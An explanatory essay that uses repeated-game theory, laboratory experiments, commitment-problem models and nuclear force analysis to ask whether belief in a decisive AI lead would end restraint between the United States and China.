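# Whether Belief in a Decisive AI Advantage Creates a Last Period for Restraint Between Rival Powers

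## Restraint between rivals and the idea of a last period

Restraint between rival powers means holding back from a move that would bring advantage now, in the expectation that the rival will do the same. It doesn't require goodwill, because each side can retaliate later, and the prospect of retaliation makes the immediate gain not worth taking. Some strategists expect advanced AI to give one power a lead so large that no rival could ever retaliate again. A government that expected to gain such a lead would have no future retaliation to fear, and a government that expected to fall behind would have little reason to wait before acting. Restraint could therefore fail well before any power had gained that lead.

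The rival powers are usually the United States and China, and each could refrain from several actions. One is sabotaging the data centres where the other trains and runs its AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes methods ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on the buildings. Another is putting an AI system in charge of nuclear launch. The system's speed might let a country fire before incoming missiles destroyed its forces, but a false alarm could then start a war that no person had chosen, and the other side would feel pressure to automate its own launch decisions.

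A developer can gain on its rivals more quietly by cutting safety work, moving people and computing power from testing its systems to making them more capable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. Slowing down to let safety catch up, which they call pacing, can be in a selfish firm's interest because the threat of a future race deters its rival from racing ahead. They wrote about companies, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort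 to build the tools for it.

These kinds of restraint depend to different degrees on how the rival would respond. A government may keep people in charge of nuclear launch, or go on testing its AI, because it fears an accident at home. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing at full speed is not an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is high enough, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. Restraint of this kind could continue after the rivalry ends. But the main reason to refrain from sabotage is the victim's expected response, so losing the prospect of future dealings would matter most there.

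### The repeated game and its final round

The theory behind the argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the American research institute RAND invented around 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race to AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) as this kind of game. In the model, the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two governments cooperate, but if the game is played only once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

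Cooperation can succeed when players face the dilemma repeatedly. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts in game theory to submit computer programs that would play it against one another many times, and reported the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The simplest program won by cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's previous move. Many more people entered a second tournament knowing the first result, and the same strategy won again.

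Axelrod found the same pattern on the western front of the First World War. In the summer of 1915, soldiers could easily have shelled the road behind the enemy's trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons and water carts. They mostly left it alone because the enemy would have retaliated by cutting off their rations too. Soldiers on both sides were disobeying their high commands, and they had no particular reason to like or trust each other. But the same small units faced one another for long periods, so a unit that broke the understanding could expect retaliation. Axelrod calls the influence of expected later dealings on a decision today "the shadow of the future".

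Suppose, though, that both sides had known that one battalion would leave the line for good the next morning. On its last evening it could have shelled the ration road without fear of retaliation. Game theorists call such a final round the last period, since nothing a player does in it can bring later reward or punishment. If both sides know that the truce will fail on the last day, restraint on the day before earns nothing, so the truce fails then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier day, back to the first. It requires that the players know in advance when the game will end. Axelrod argues that cooperation need not unravel when they cannot tell which meeting will be the last. People also do not reliably reason this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Howard Raiffa had reported by 1951 that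 subjects in his informal experiments did not.

Axelrod, writing during the Cold War, applied the lesson to the superpowers. He thought that once the United States and the Soviet Union knew they would be dealing with each other indefinitely, the preconditions for cooperation would exist, whatever their leaders felt about each other. He added that each side must be able to detect violations before they accumulate so far that the victim's response no longer deters. An AI lead that settled the contest for good would undermine both conditions, because the relationship would have an end and a violation that went unnoticed for long enough would leave the victim unable to respond.

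An AI race, like other arms competition, also differs from the textbook game because the competitors' choices determine how long it runs. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on arms and technology races, points out that most formal models of technology races assume a known finish, and that repeated games assume an infinite horizon. Real arms competition has no fixed length. A government that sprints for a decisive lead therefore brings the last period closer for itself and its rival.

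### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the imagined end of the contest a "decisive strategic advantage", which is now the usual term. Under the definition quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, an actor has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition covers only the ability to dominate, and Bostrom treated whether the holder would use it as a separate question. If the holder did use it, the result could be what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

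The reasoning is older than the term. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and the cycle would leave people far behind. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s and influenced Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought the jump might take days or even hours. At that speed, the first project to take off would have no serious competitors, because everyone else would be decades behind before they could react.

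Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into an argument about national strategy. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to the technological gap between the two sides in the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition lost 292 people in that war, while he puts Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000. He expects the advantage to be decisive even against a nuclear power, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough if AI sharply accelerates its own progress.

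His view of arms control follows from this. He argues that nuclear agreements in the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could have overpowered the other by rushing to build more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme wins everything, and he calls an agreement under those conditions "extremely unstable". This is last-period reasoning, because a side that wins by breaking the agreement can no longer be punished for it.

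Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the decisive-advantage thesis, which it treats as the dominant narrative among Washington's AI policy specialists.

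Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between two advantages that AI might give a state. The first is "subnuclear dominance", for instance through a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure while leaving its nuclear deterrent intact. The second is a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and give the winner control over the rival's fate. Only the monopoly clearly creates a last period, because a country left with nothing but its nuclear deterrent can still retaliate, and its rival still has to consider future consequences. They also shift attention from the leader to the follower, which may be tempted to strike while it still can. They propose basing deterrence on mutual threats of sabotage.

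### What the argument needs

The argument that AI would create a last period depends on five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One power must first get far enough ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in what it calls the dominance doctrine expect this to happen. Once AI systems do most AI research, they expect progress to compound and the leader's advantage to keep growing, so that even a small initial lead becomes impossible to close. Pimpale is less sure, because present-day language models take a long time to train. He would expect progress to superintelligence to take months or years at best, with several projects advancing at once and none massively ahead.

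The lead must then let its holder either disarm the rival or outgrow it. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), disarming the rival would require superintelligence to bring a very sudden leap in military power and to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. A gradual gain would give other states time to keep up or interfere. Outgrowing the rival would require no attack. Forethought considers a country whose growth rate keeps rising with the size of its economy until it produces more than 99 per cent of world output. The objection it takes most seriously is diffusion, in which followers copy technology that the leader worked hard to discover.

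The advantage also has to last. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as one that lets its holder secure the outcomes it prefers and sustain that position indefinitely. They note that America's adversaries might instead expect to catch up in AI or find another source of strength, which would make America's advantage temporary. This difference matters because a leader that expects to be overtaken in ten years will have to live with a rival that remembers how it behaved.

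Superior technology does not by itself give a state control over another country. Pimpale observes that a new weapon may need physical experiments, a great deal of energy and a place in existing forces, and that it may not work properly in the field. He also includes "plausible political will" in his definition of a decisive advantage, because he thinks a method that a government would never use can hardly count as decisive. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thought that many of the factors that stop people from exploiting such an advantage, such as reluctance to stake everything on an even bet, would not apply to an artificial system. The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winning state can control its own AI.

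Finally, a government has to believe all of this early enough to act on it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state unaware that superintelligence could be decisive would lack a motive to race for it. Likewise, officials who do not foresee a last period will not abandon restraint because of it.

### Belief and truth

The last claim concerns what governments expect, while the other four concern technology, economics and war. Governments act on their expectations, which can be wrong in either direction. Patell and Guest think a decisive advantage may well be technically impossible, but they warn that if America's adversaries perceive its AI development as a severe enough threat, the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States may rise. Preventive action means sabotage or attack now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A mistaken belief could therefore end restraint over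 a danger that did not exist. Conversely, if a decisive lead were a year away and neither government believed it, both would keep protecting a shared future that one of them was about to lose.

The leader and the follower would also abandon restraint because of different beliefs. The leader has to expect that it will win, that the win will last and that nobody will be able to punish it. The follower need only fear that the leader might gain a decisive advantage and would use it against the follower. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary could doubt: that AI can confer a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would want to use one to destroy the adversary as an independent state. An adversary with any of these doubts would find waiting more tolerable.

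Reassurance from the leader would remove some of the fear, but expecting a last period weakens reassurance too. Patell and Guest note that states usually hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings, which works only if other states will have later chances to impose consequences. A state with a decisive advantage might stop caring about those consequences. Patell and Guest think its reputation would still matter somewhat, but probably too little to make a promise believable by itself.

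A government may hold back even when it firmly believes that time is running out. Pimpale recounts that in the late 1940s and early 1950s both superpowers knew the American lead in usable atomic weapons would be short. Senior American officers argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases, American leaders knew the opportunity would pass and did not act on it.

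## How an expected end changes the reasons to cooperate

The American officers who urged Eisenhower to start a preventive war had a temporary opportunity in mind, whereas backward induction concerns a relationship that will end. How much it weakens the reasons to cooperate depends on what the players know about the ending and whether they can cause it themselves.

Suppose two powers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. After every round, each sees what the other did. Each values a payoff one round away at 90 per cent of the same payoff now, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. Each power cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round.

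If the game never ends, a power that cooperates gets 3 now, 2.7 from the next round, 2.43 from the one after and so on, for a total of 30. A power that defects today gets 5 now and then 1 a round, discounted at the same rate, for a total of 14, so restraint is the better choice.

### An end on a known date

Now suppose both powers know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. By backward induction, cooperation fails in the tenth round, then in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Each power ends up with about 6.5 instead of the 19.5 it would have got from ten rounds of cooperation.

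More patience would not help, and neither would a longer game. The argument works just as well for a thousand rounds as for ten.

### An end that could come at any time

Few rivalries have an end date that everyone knows. Suppose instead that after each round there is some chance that the game stops, for reasons neither power controls. Future payoffs are then worth less both because they come later and because they may never come. If delay alone reduces a payoff one round away to 0.9 of its face value, and *p* is the chance of another round, the payoff is worth 0.9*p* of that value.

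Cooperation is now worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9*p*). Defection is worth 5 today plus the discounted stream of 1s that follows, if anything follows. Comparing the two gives a simple rule. Cooperation can hold if

0.9*p* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a power gains in the current round by defecting instead of cooperating, and the denominator is the gap between the temptation and punishment payoffs. The condition holds when *p* is at least about 56 per cent, so restraint can survive a risk of up to about 44 per cent that each round is the last. At that risk, the players expect the game to last little more than two rounds, but cooperation can still survive because neither power ever knows that it is in the final round.

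The rule shows only that cooperation is possible. If each power expects the other to defect, both will defect, however long the game is likely to last.

### An end that the defector causes

A decisive AI lead would not arrive from outside in this way. One side would bring it about, probably by breaking whatever restraint the two had kept. So suppose that a power that defects has a chance *q* of winning dominance, worth *W* to it from the next round on. If the attempt fails, the two powers fall into an open race with no restraint on either side, worth 1 a round, or 10 in all. The defector's expected total is

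5 + 0.9 × [*qW* + 10(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to 14 + 0.9*q*(*W* − 10).

Restraint holds if this is no more than the 30 that cooperation is worth. If dominance is worth 100, a power will hold back as long as it puts its chance of success below about 20 per cent. If dominance is worth 50, the limit is 44 per cent (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). If it is worth 1,000, the limit falls below 2 per cent. If dominance is worth less than about 28, the attempt would not be justified even if success were certain.

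A government could therefore believe that a decisive win was possible and still rationally choose restraint, if the prize was too small or the odds too low to justify the gamble. The example leaves out each power's fear that the other will try first, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

Patience also supports cooperation less than it does when the end is uncertain. If both powers cared more about the future, cooperation would be worth more to them, but so would permanent dominance. Urging leaders to think long term therefore won't deter them if they see permanent dominance as a possible outcome. A prize of 100 is worth the same as earning 10 a round for ever at a discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the acceptable chance of success rises only from 20 to 22 per cent, and even greater patience would barely raise it further.

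In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes an extreme case in which two gunslingers would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Fearon argues that repeating the game cannot help them, however much they value future payoffs, because a dead player cannot retaliate. His conclusion depends on the stealthy shot being reliable. If it often missed and started a gunfight, each gunslinger would have to weigh the gain from killing the other against the risk of a gunfight.

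Fearon also argues that not every technology that favours attack has this effect. The problem arises when a state is more likely to win by attacking than by defending. A technology might instead make total victory and total defeat both more likely and stalemate less likely, and states that care most about survival could then find war less attractive. An AI weapon that might bring either total victory or the attacker's destruction would be of this second kind, so it wouldn't necessarily create the gunslingers' problem, despite the high stakes.

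### Why cooperation can survive a known end

Even when the final date is fixed, the unravelling argument holds only if each player is sure that the other is selfish and rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on without limit. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, asked what happens if one player sees a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, the copying strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments.

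A selfish opponent then has a reason to pose as a copier by playing tit-for-tat. If it defects without provocation, which a true copier would never do, it reveals that it is selfish, and both players defect for the rest of the game. It would gain in one round and lose in every later one. If it keeps playing tit-for-tat, the other player remains unsure and has a reason to keep cooperating. The unsure player risks little by doing so. If it stops as soon as the other defects, it is exploited for only one round, while many rounds of cooperation may follow if the opponent really is a copier.

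Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, their formula implies that a selfish player will go on copying while more than 62 rounds remain, provided that the other sees a 10 per cent chance of facing a true copier. If that chance is 1 per cent, the figure is 602. In a game of ten thousand rounds, even a 1 per cent chance therefore supports cooperation for nearly the whole game. In a game of 20 rounds, the formula does not ensure any cooperation, but the bound is loose and cooperation may last much longer than the formula implies. Kreps and colleagues note that, for one set of payoffs, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the final one.

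The doubt doesn't even have to be real. Suppose the first player is selfish and the second knows it, but the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first still poses as a copier, hoping to deceive the second. The second plays along and pretends to be deceived, because the pretence benefits them both.

Uncertainty about the date has a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, players can cooperate in equilibrium when the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. If two governments both expected a decisive AI system within the decade but had no agreed date for it, the argument that cooperation must unravel from the last round would not strictly apply to them.

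The payoffs within a single round can also protect cooperation. A single round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, meaning one pair of moves from which neither player would gain by departing alone. Selfish players will therefore play the last round the same way whatever came before, so they can't use it to reward or punish earlier moves. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that under weak conditions, which the prisoner's dilemma fails because it has only one equilibrium, players in a long enough game can achieve on average almost any feasible result that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them.

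Adding a third move to the example shows how a second equilibrium helps. The move could be joining a shared inspection scheme, which gives each power 2 if both join and nothing if only one does. Neither power would join or leave the scheme on its own, so the last round could now end with both earning 2 or with both defecting and earning 1. The powers can agree to cooperate until three rounds remain and then run the scheme, with any earlier defection leading to mutual defection until the end. A power that cheats in the round before the scheme begins gains 2 immediately but loses 1 in each of the three later rounds. That loss is worth about 2.4 after discounting, so cheating leaves the power worse off. Two rounds of the scheme would be too few to deter cheating, which is why the theorem needs a long enough game.

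An AI race might have more than one equilibrium for a simpler reason. If racing while the other power holds back carries a serious risk of an accident that would also hurt the racer, the temptation payoff could fall from 5 to, say, 2. Each power would then prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their places. Cooperation is an equilibrium even in the last round of such a game, so a known end does not undermine it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model faced a similar situation when the risk of disaster was high enough to make full-speed racing a mistake for at least one of them.

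Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in a stag hunt, because a power that expects the other to race does better by racing. Kreps and colleagues described cooperation in this situation as bootstrapping, since it happens only if each side already expects it from the other. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell considers games of this kind a weak explanation for wars that leave both sides worse off. He sees little reason to expect rational players to settle on an outcome that both dislike unless some theory can explain why they would.

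All of these arguments explain how cooperation can survive a known end date, but they are much less help when defecting could win a large prize. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a selfish player waits to defect because defecting early earns a little extra once and gives up the gains from many rounds of cooperation. If a single early defection might win 100, waiting could be the worse choice. A large enough prize would likewise turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the value of winning would outweigh the danger of an accident.

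### Experiments with fixed and random endings

Economists have tested how people behave when they know a game will end. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each, against anonymous opponents who changed from game to game. In each round, both students earned 60 pfennigs if they both cooperated and 10 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50.

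The students first learned to cooperate and then learned to stop shortly before the end, whereas backward induction would require them to defect from the start. In the fourth game, only 6 of the 18 pairs cooperated through at least the first four rounds and then, once someone defected, defected to the end. By the 23rd game, all 18 pairs did so. In the 13th game, the students intended, on average, to defect first at about round 9.2. By the 25th game, that average had fallen to 7.4, with one group of players at 5.5 and another still at 9.0. Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether cooperation would eventually have disappeared or settled at some lower level.

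This pattern fits poorly with the theory that doubts about the opponent explain everything. Selten and Stoecker pointed out that the model of Kreps and colleagues predicts long cooperation and late defection from the first game, whereas the students in their own experiment took many games to start playing that way. But *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, tested the model directly and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. It also found that players defected later as they gained experience, the opposite of what happened in Bielefeld.

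Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, then ran their own with New York University undergraduates. Each student played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation easier or harder. Beginners tended to switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they adopted "threshold strategies", cooperating as long as the other player did until a chosen round, and defecting from then on. This reduced isolated early defections, so cooperation at the start of a game could rise. But players also gradually chose earlier rounds to begin defecting. Whether experience seemed to help or hurt cooperation depended on which change was faster.

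Cooperation therefore did unravel, but it could do so very slowly. In the eight-round game with the easier payoffs, first-round cooperation was still close to 90 per cent near the end of the experiment. When Embrey and colleagues simulated players with much more experience, some cooperation survived in the games that had started out most cooperative.

They also questioned the common explanation that people cooperate more in longer games because reasoning back through many rounds is too hard. A longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, while a cautious player still risks being exploited only once. To separate the two effects, they compared a four-round game whose payoffs favoured cooperation with an eight-round game whose payoffs discouraged it. They set the payoffs so that a player in either game needed the same confidence that the other would cooperate before it was worth trying.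 First-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent. Applied to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their measure implies that a player in a four-round game should start by cooperating if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that the other will cooperate until someone defects. In an eight-round game, 8 per cent is enough. These figures assume that each player either follows that strategy or defects throughout.

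Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the effect of a fixed end by comparing games that had one with games that did not. In half of his sessions, a subject rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. In the other half, games had a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the dice games. The 390 subjects were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and earned $18.94 on average. Dal Bó excluded the first three games of each type, when subjects were still learning. In the remaining dice games, subjects cooperated about 9 per cent of the time when the game had no chance of continuing, 27 per cent when the chance was one in two and 38 per cent when it was three in four.

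The comparison between endings was clearest in games that lasted four rounds or were expected to.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | Four rounds, known in advance | Random end, four rounds expected |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| Round 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

The gap in the first round matters most for the idea of a last period, because students who knew when the game would end showed less restraint even though the end was still three rounds away. Later work supports the view that players anticipate such endings. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they thought their opponents would do. The answers were generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently in games with fixed and random endings.

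Dal Bó's data also allow a test of the rule for uncertain endings. He used two sets of payoffs, for which the rule requires a continuation chance of at least 54 per cent and 45 per cent respectively. When the chance was 50 per cent, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of outcomes with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. So people responded to the threshold, although most pairs above it still failed to cooperate. Even with a 75 per cent chance of continuing, both players cooperated only about a quarter of the time at best.

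Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found much weaker effects. They had 80 students play in pairs for at least 22 rounds. Pairs who knew that round 22 was the last cooperated 42 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for pairs who had no information about the end. For the remaining pairs the end was random, with a chance of continuing after round 22 of either one in six or five in six. In theory, only the higher chance could support cooperation, but the rates in these two groups were almost identical, at 60 and 61 per cent. None of the differences between the four groups was statistically significant. The known end visibly reduced cooperation only in the last three rounds.

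With ten pairs in each version, the experiment could have detected only large differences. Each pair also played a single long game, so unlike Dal Bó's subjects, they couldn't learn from one ending how to approach the next. All the pairs faced much the same situation for most of the session, because the random draw applied only after round 22. The two studies are consistent if people need practice before a distant end affects what they do now.

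Some experimental evidence also supports the effect of a second equilibrium. *Can subgame perfect equilibrium threats foster cooperation?* (2013) compares ordinary prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length with versions that have an extra equilibrium in each round. Cooperation rose when the extra equilibrium was strict, meaning that a player who deviated from it unilaterally would earn less, but not when the player would earn the same.

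Governments differ from these students in ways that could make cooperation either more or less likely to break down early. A state facing the end of a rivalry has not had 20 earlier endings to learn from, so it might react as slowly as a beginner. But it employs people to reason about the future, and some of them have already written out the last-period argument in full. The students played anonymously for the price of a few meals, and after every round they saw exactly what their opponents had done. A government may take months to discover sabotage and may never be sure who was responsible. Most importantly, no player in these experiments could end the game by defecting, or win a prize many times larger than the total gains from cooperation. The experiments are therefore good evidence about fixed and random endings, but very little evidence about the ending that strategists fear from AI.

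### The commitment problem

Restraint can also fail when nobody expects the relationship to end. A state that is losing ground may attack because it expects to live with a stronger rival for a long time. Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later be strong enough to break it and can't credibly promise not to. Fearon stresses that this can happen even if the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. The gunslingers' inability to promise not to shoot is another form of the commitment problem.

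In Powell's model, two states divide a stream of benefits. Neither can bind itself to a future division, and either can fight for the whole stream, though fighting destroys part of it. The weaker state expects to grow stronger. To keep the peace, it must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting now. Powell finds that no believable offer will be enough if the shift in power is sufficiently large and fast.

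Suppose, for example, that two states are dividing benefits worth 1 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10, and war would destroy a fifth of it. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, to it. Next round, the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 20 to 70 per cent. It could then get 5.6 by fighting and won't accept less, so it can credibly promise its rival at most 4.4 of the future stream, which is worth just under 4 today. Even if the rising state also gives up all of this round's benefits, its offer is worth only about 5. That is less than the 6.4 the declining state expects from fighting, so it attacks, and the war destroys benefits that the two could have shared.

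If the rising state's chance of winning were going to increase only to 30 per cent, the best believable offer would be 7.8 and peace could hold. The turning point in this case is an increase to 50 per cent. If the same change in power were spread over enough rounds, the declining state could take its compensation gradually, without relying on a promise that its rival would later want to break.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point without the algebra. The rising state wants to promise not to exploit its future position, and the declining state wants to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

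In a last period, a state defects because no one can punish it later, whereas in a commitment problem, a declining state attacks because it expects many later rounds and expects to do badly in them. People often confuse the two because both involve a state acting early out of concern about the future. A commitment problem can arise without a last period, since Powell's two states could go on dividing benefits forever. Conversely, two powers of equal and unchanging strength could face a last period if both knew when their dealings would stop. The generals who advised Eisenhower to attack the Soviet Union had a commitment problem in mind, since they expected the Soviet Union to remain a danger if it survived.

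The two ideas also imply different likely aggressors. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) observes that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should avoid war, since peace lets it keep growing stronger. In those models, the danger comes from the declining state. A self-caused last period, by contrast, tempts whichever power thinks it can win for good, which may well be the one pulling ahead. Monteiro and Debs add that history doesn't always follow the models, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War as states that were weak and rising when they went to war.

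An AI race could produce both problems at once. A leader close to a decisive advantage might stop worrying about retaliation, while the follower would face a very large and fast shift in power. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Its argument doesn't depend on the game ending, since the follower could have reason enough to act if it expected to survive as a much weaker state, dependent on the leader's terms.

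Whether the declining state would attack depends heavily on how much a war would destroy. If fighting destroyed half of the benefits in the worked case instead of a fifth, attacking today would be worth only 4 to the declining state. The rising state could then credibly offer at least 5.5 even if it were certain to win any war from the next round on, so no shift in power, however sudden, would make an attack worthwhile. A war between nuclear powers would be very destructive as long as both sides' weapons can survive a first strike.

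## Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear rival?

Nuclear weapons deter an attacker only if enough of them would survive the attack to retaliate with unacceptable damage. The weapons that could do this form a second-strike force. A disarming strike is meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. If an AI lead made such a strike reliable, the leader would no longer have to fear retaliation, and the last period would be real. Otherwise, the loser of an AI race could still destroy the winner's cities.

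The political scientist Daryl Press explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) that disarming a nuclear power is difficult for physical reasons. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide. Each is so destructive that an attacker has to find nearly all of them. Missiles are also hard to stop, so a weapon that survives the strike will probably reach its target.

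### What the strike would have to achieve

Nuclear powers use several kinds of launcher, which pose different problems for an attacker. Missile silos have known positions, but they are heavily reinforced and their missiles can launch quickly. Russia and China, but not the United States, also have mobile launchers, which are large trucks that move missiles between hiding places. Missile submarines are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

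An attacker would have to hit all of these almost simultaneously, before the victim could fire. Many nuclear powers plan to launch on warning, firing back when sensors detect an attack and before the first warhead lands. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things that a disarming strike must achieve: preventing a launch on warning, destroying the silos, destroying the mobile launchers, destroying the submarines, intercepting any missiles that survive, and overcoming the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, the expected fallout from even a perfect strike would have killed tens of millions of people in the target country.

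An attacker might also try to cut the command networks that carry launch orders, but some countries have prepared for that. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders could no longer order it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether it ever became fully operational.

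The size of the task also depends on the rival's arsenal.

| Early to mid-2026 | Warheads in the military stockpile | Warheads deployed |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 620 | about 34 |
| Russia | about 4,400 | over 1,700 |
| United States | about 3,700 | over 1,700 |

The Chinese total comes from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen and Korda (2026), who consider China's arsenal the fastest-growing of any nuclear power. China probably keeps most of its warheads in storage, and Kristensen (2026) stresses that the estimate of 34 on launchers is very uncertain. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields. The American stockpile figure comes from *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026). The other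 figures come from Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. Russia spreads its forces widely, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 126 missiles in silos, 198 on mobile launchers and 13 missile submarines.

### How reliable it would have to be

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If it has a 99 per cent chance against each target, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of them, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each target, or about one failure in 2,000 attempts.

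One surviving submarine could do enormous damage. The eight Russian submarines that carry Bulava missiles have 672 warheads in total, or 84 each. If 1 per cent of China's warheads got through, about six would hit the attacker. If 10 per cent got through, 62 would.

Experts disagree about how much risk of retaliation a government would accept. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Press finds a similar division over how certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. Optimists believe that even a small risk of losing a couple of cities deters any sane leader, while pessimists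 want a deterrent that would work against an enraged or desperate one. He notes that nearly all nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists when building their own forces. China was the exception for years, but it has begun to build a force with which it could be sure of retaliating.

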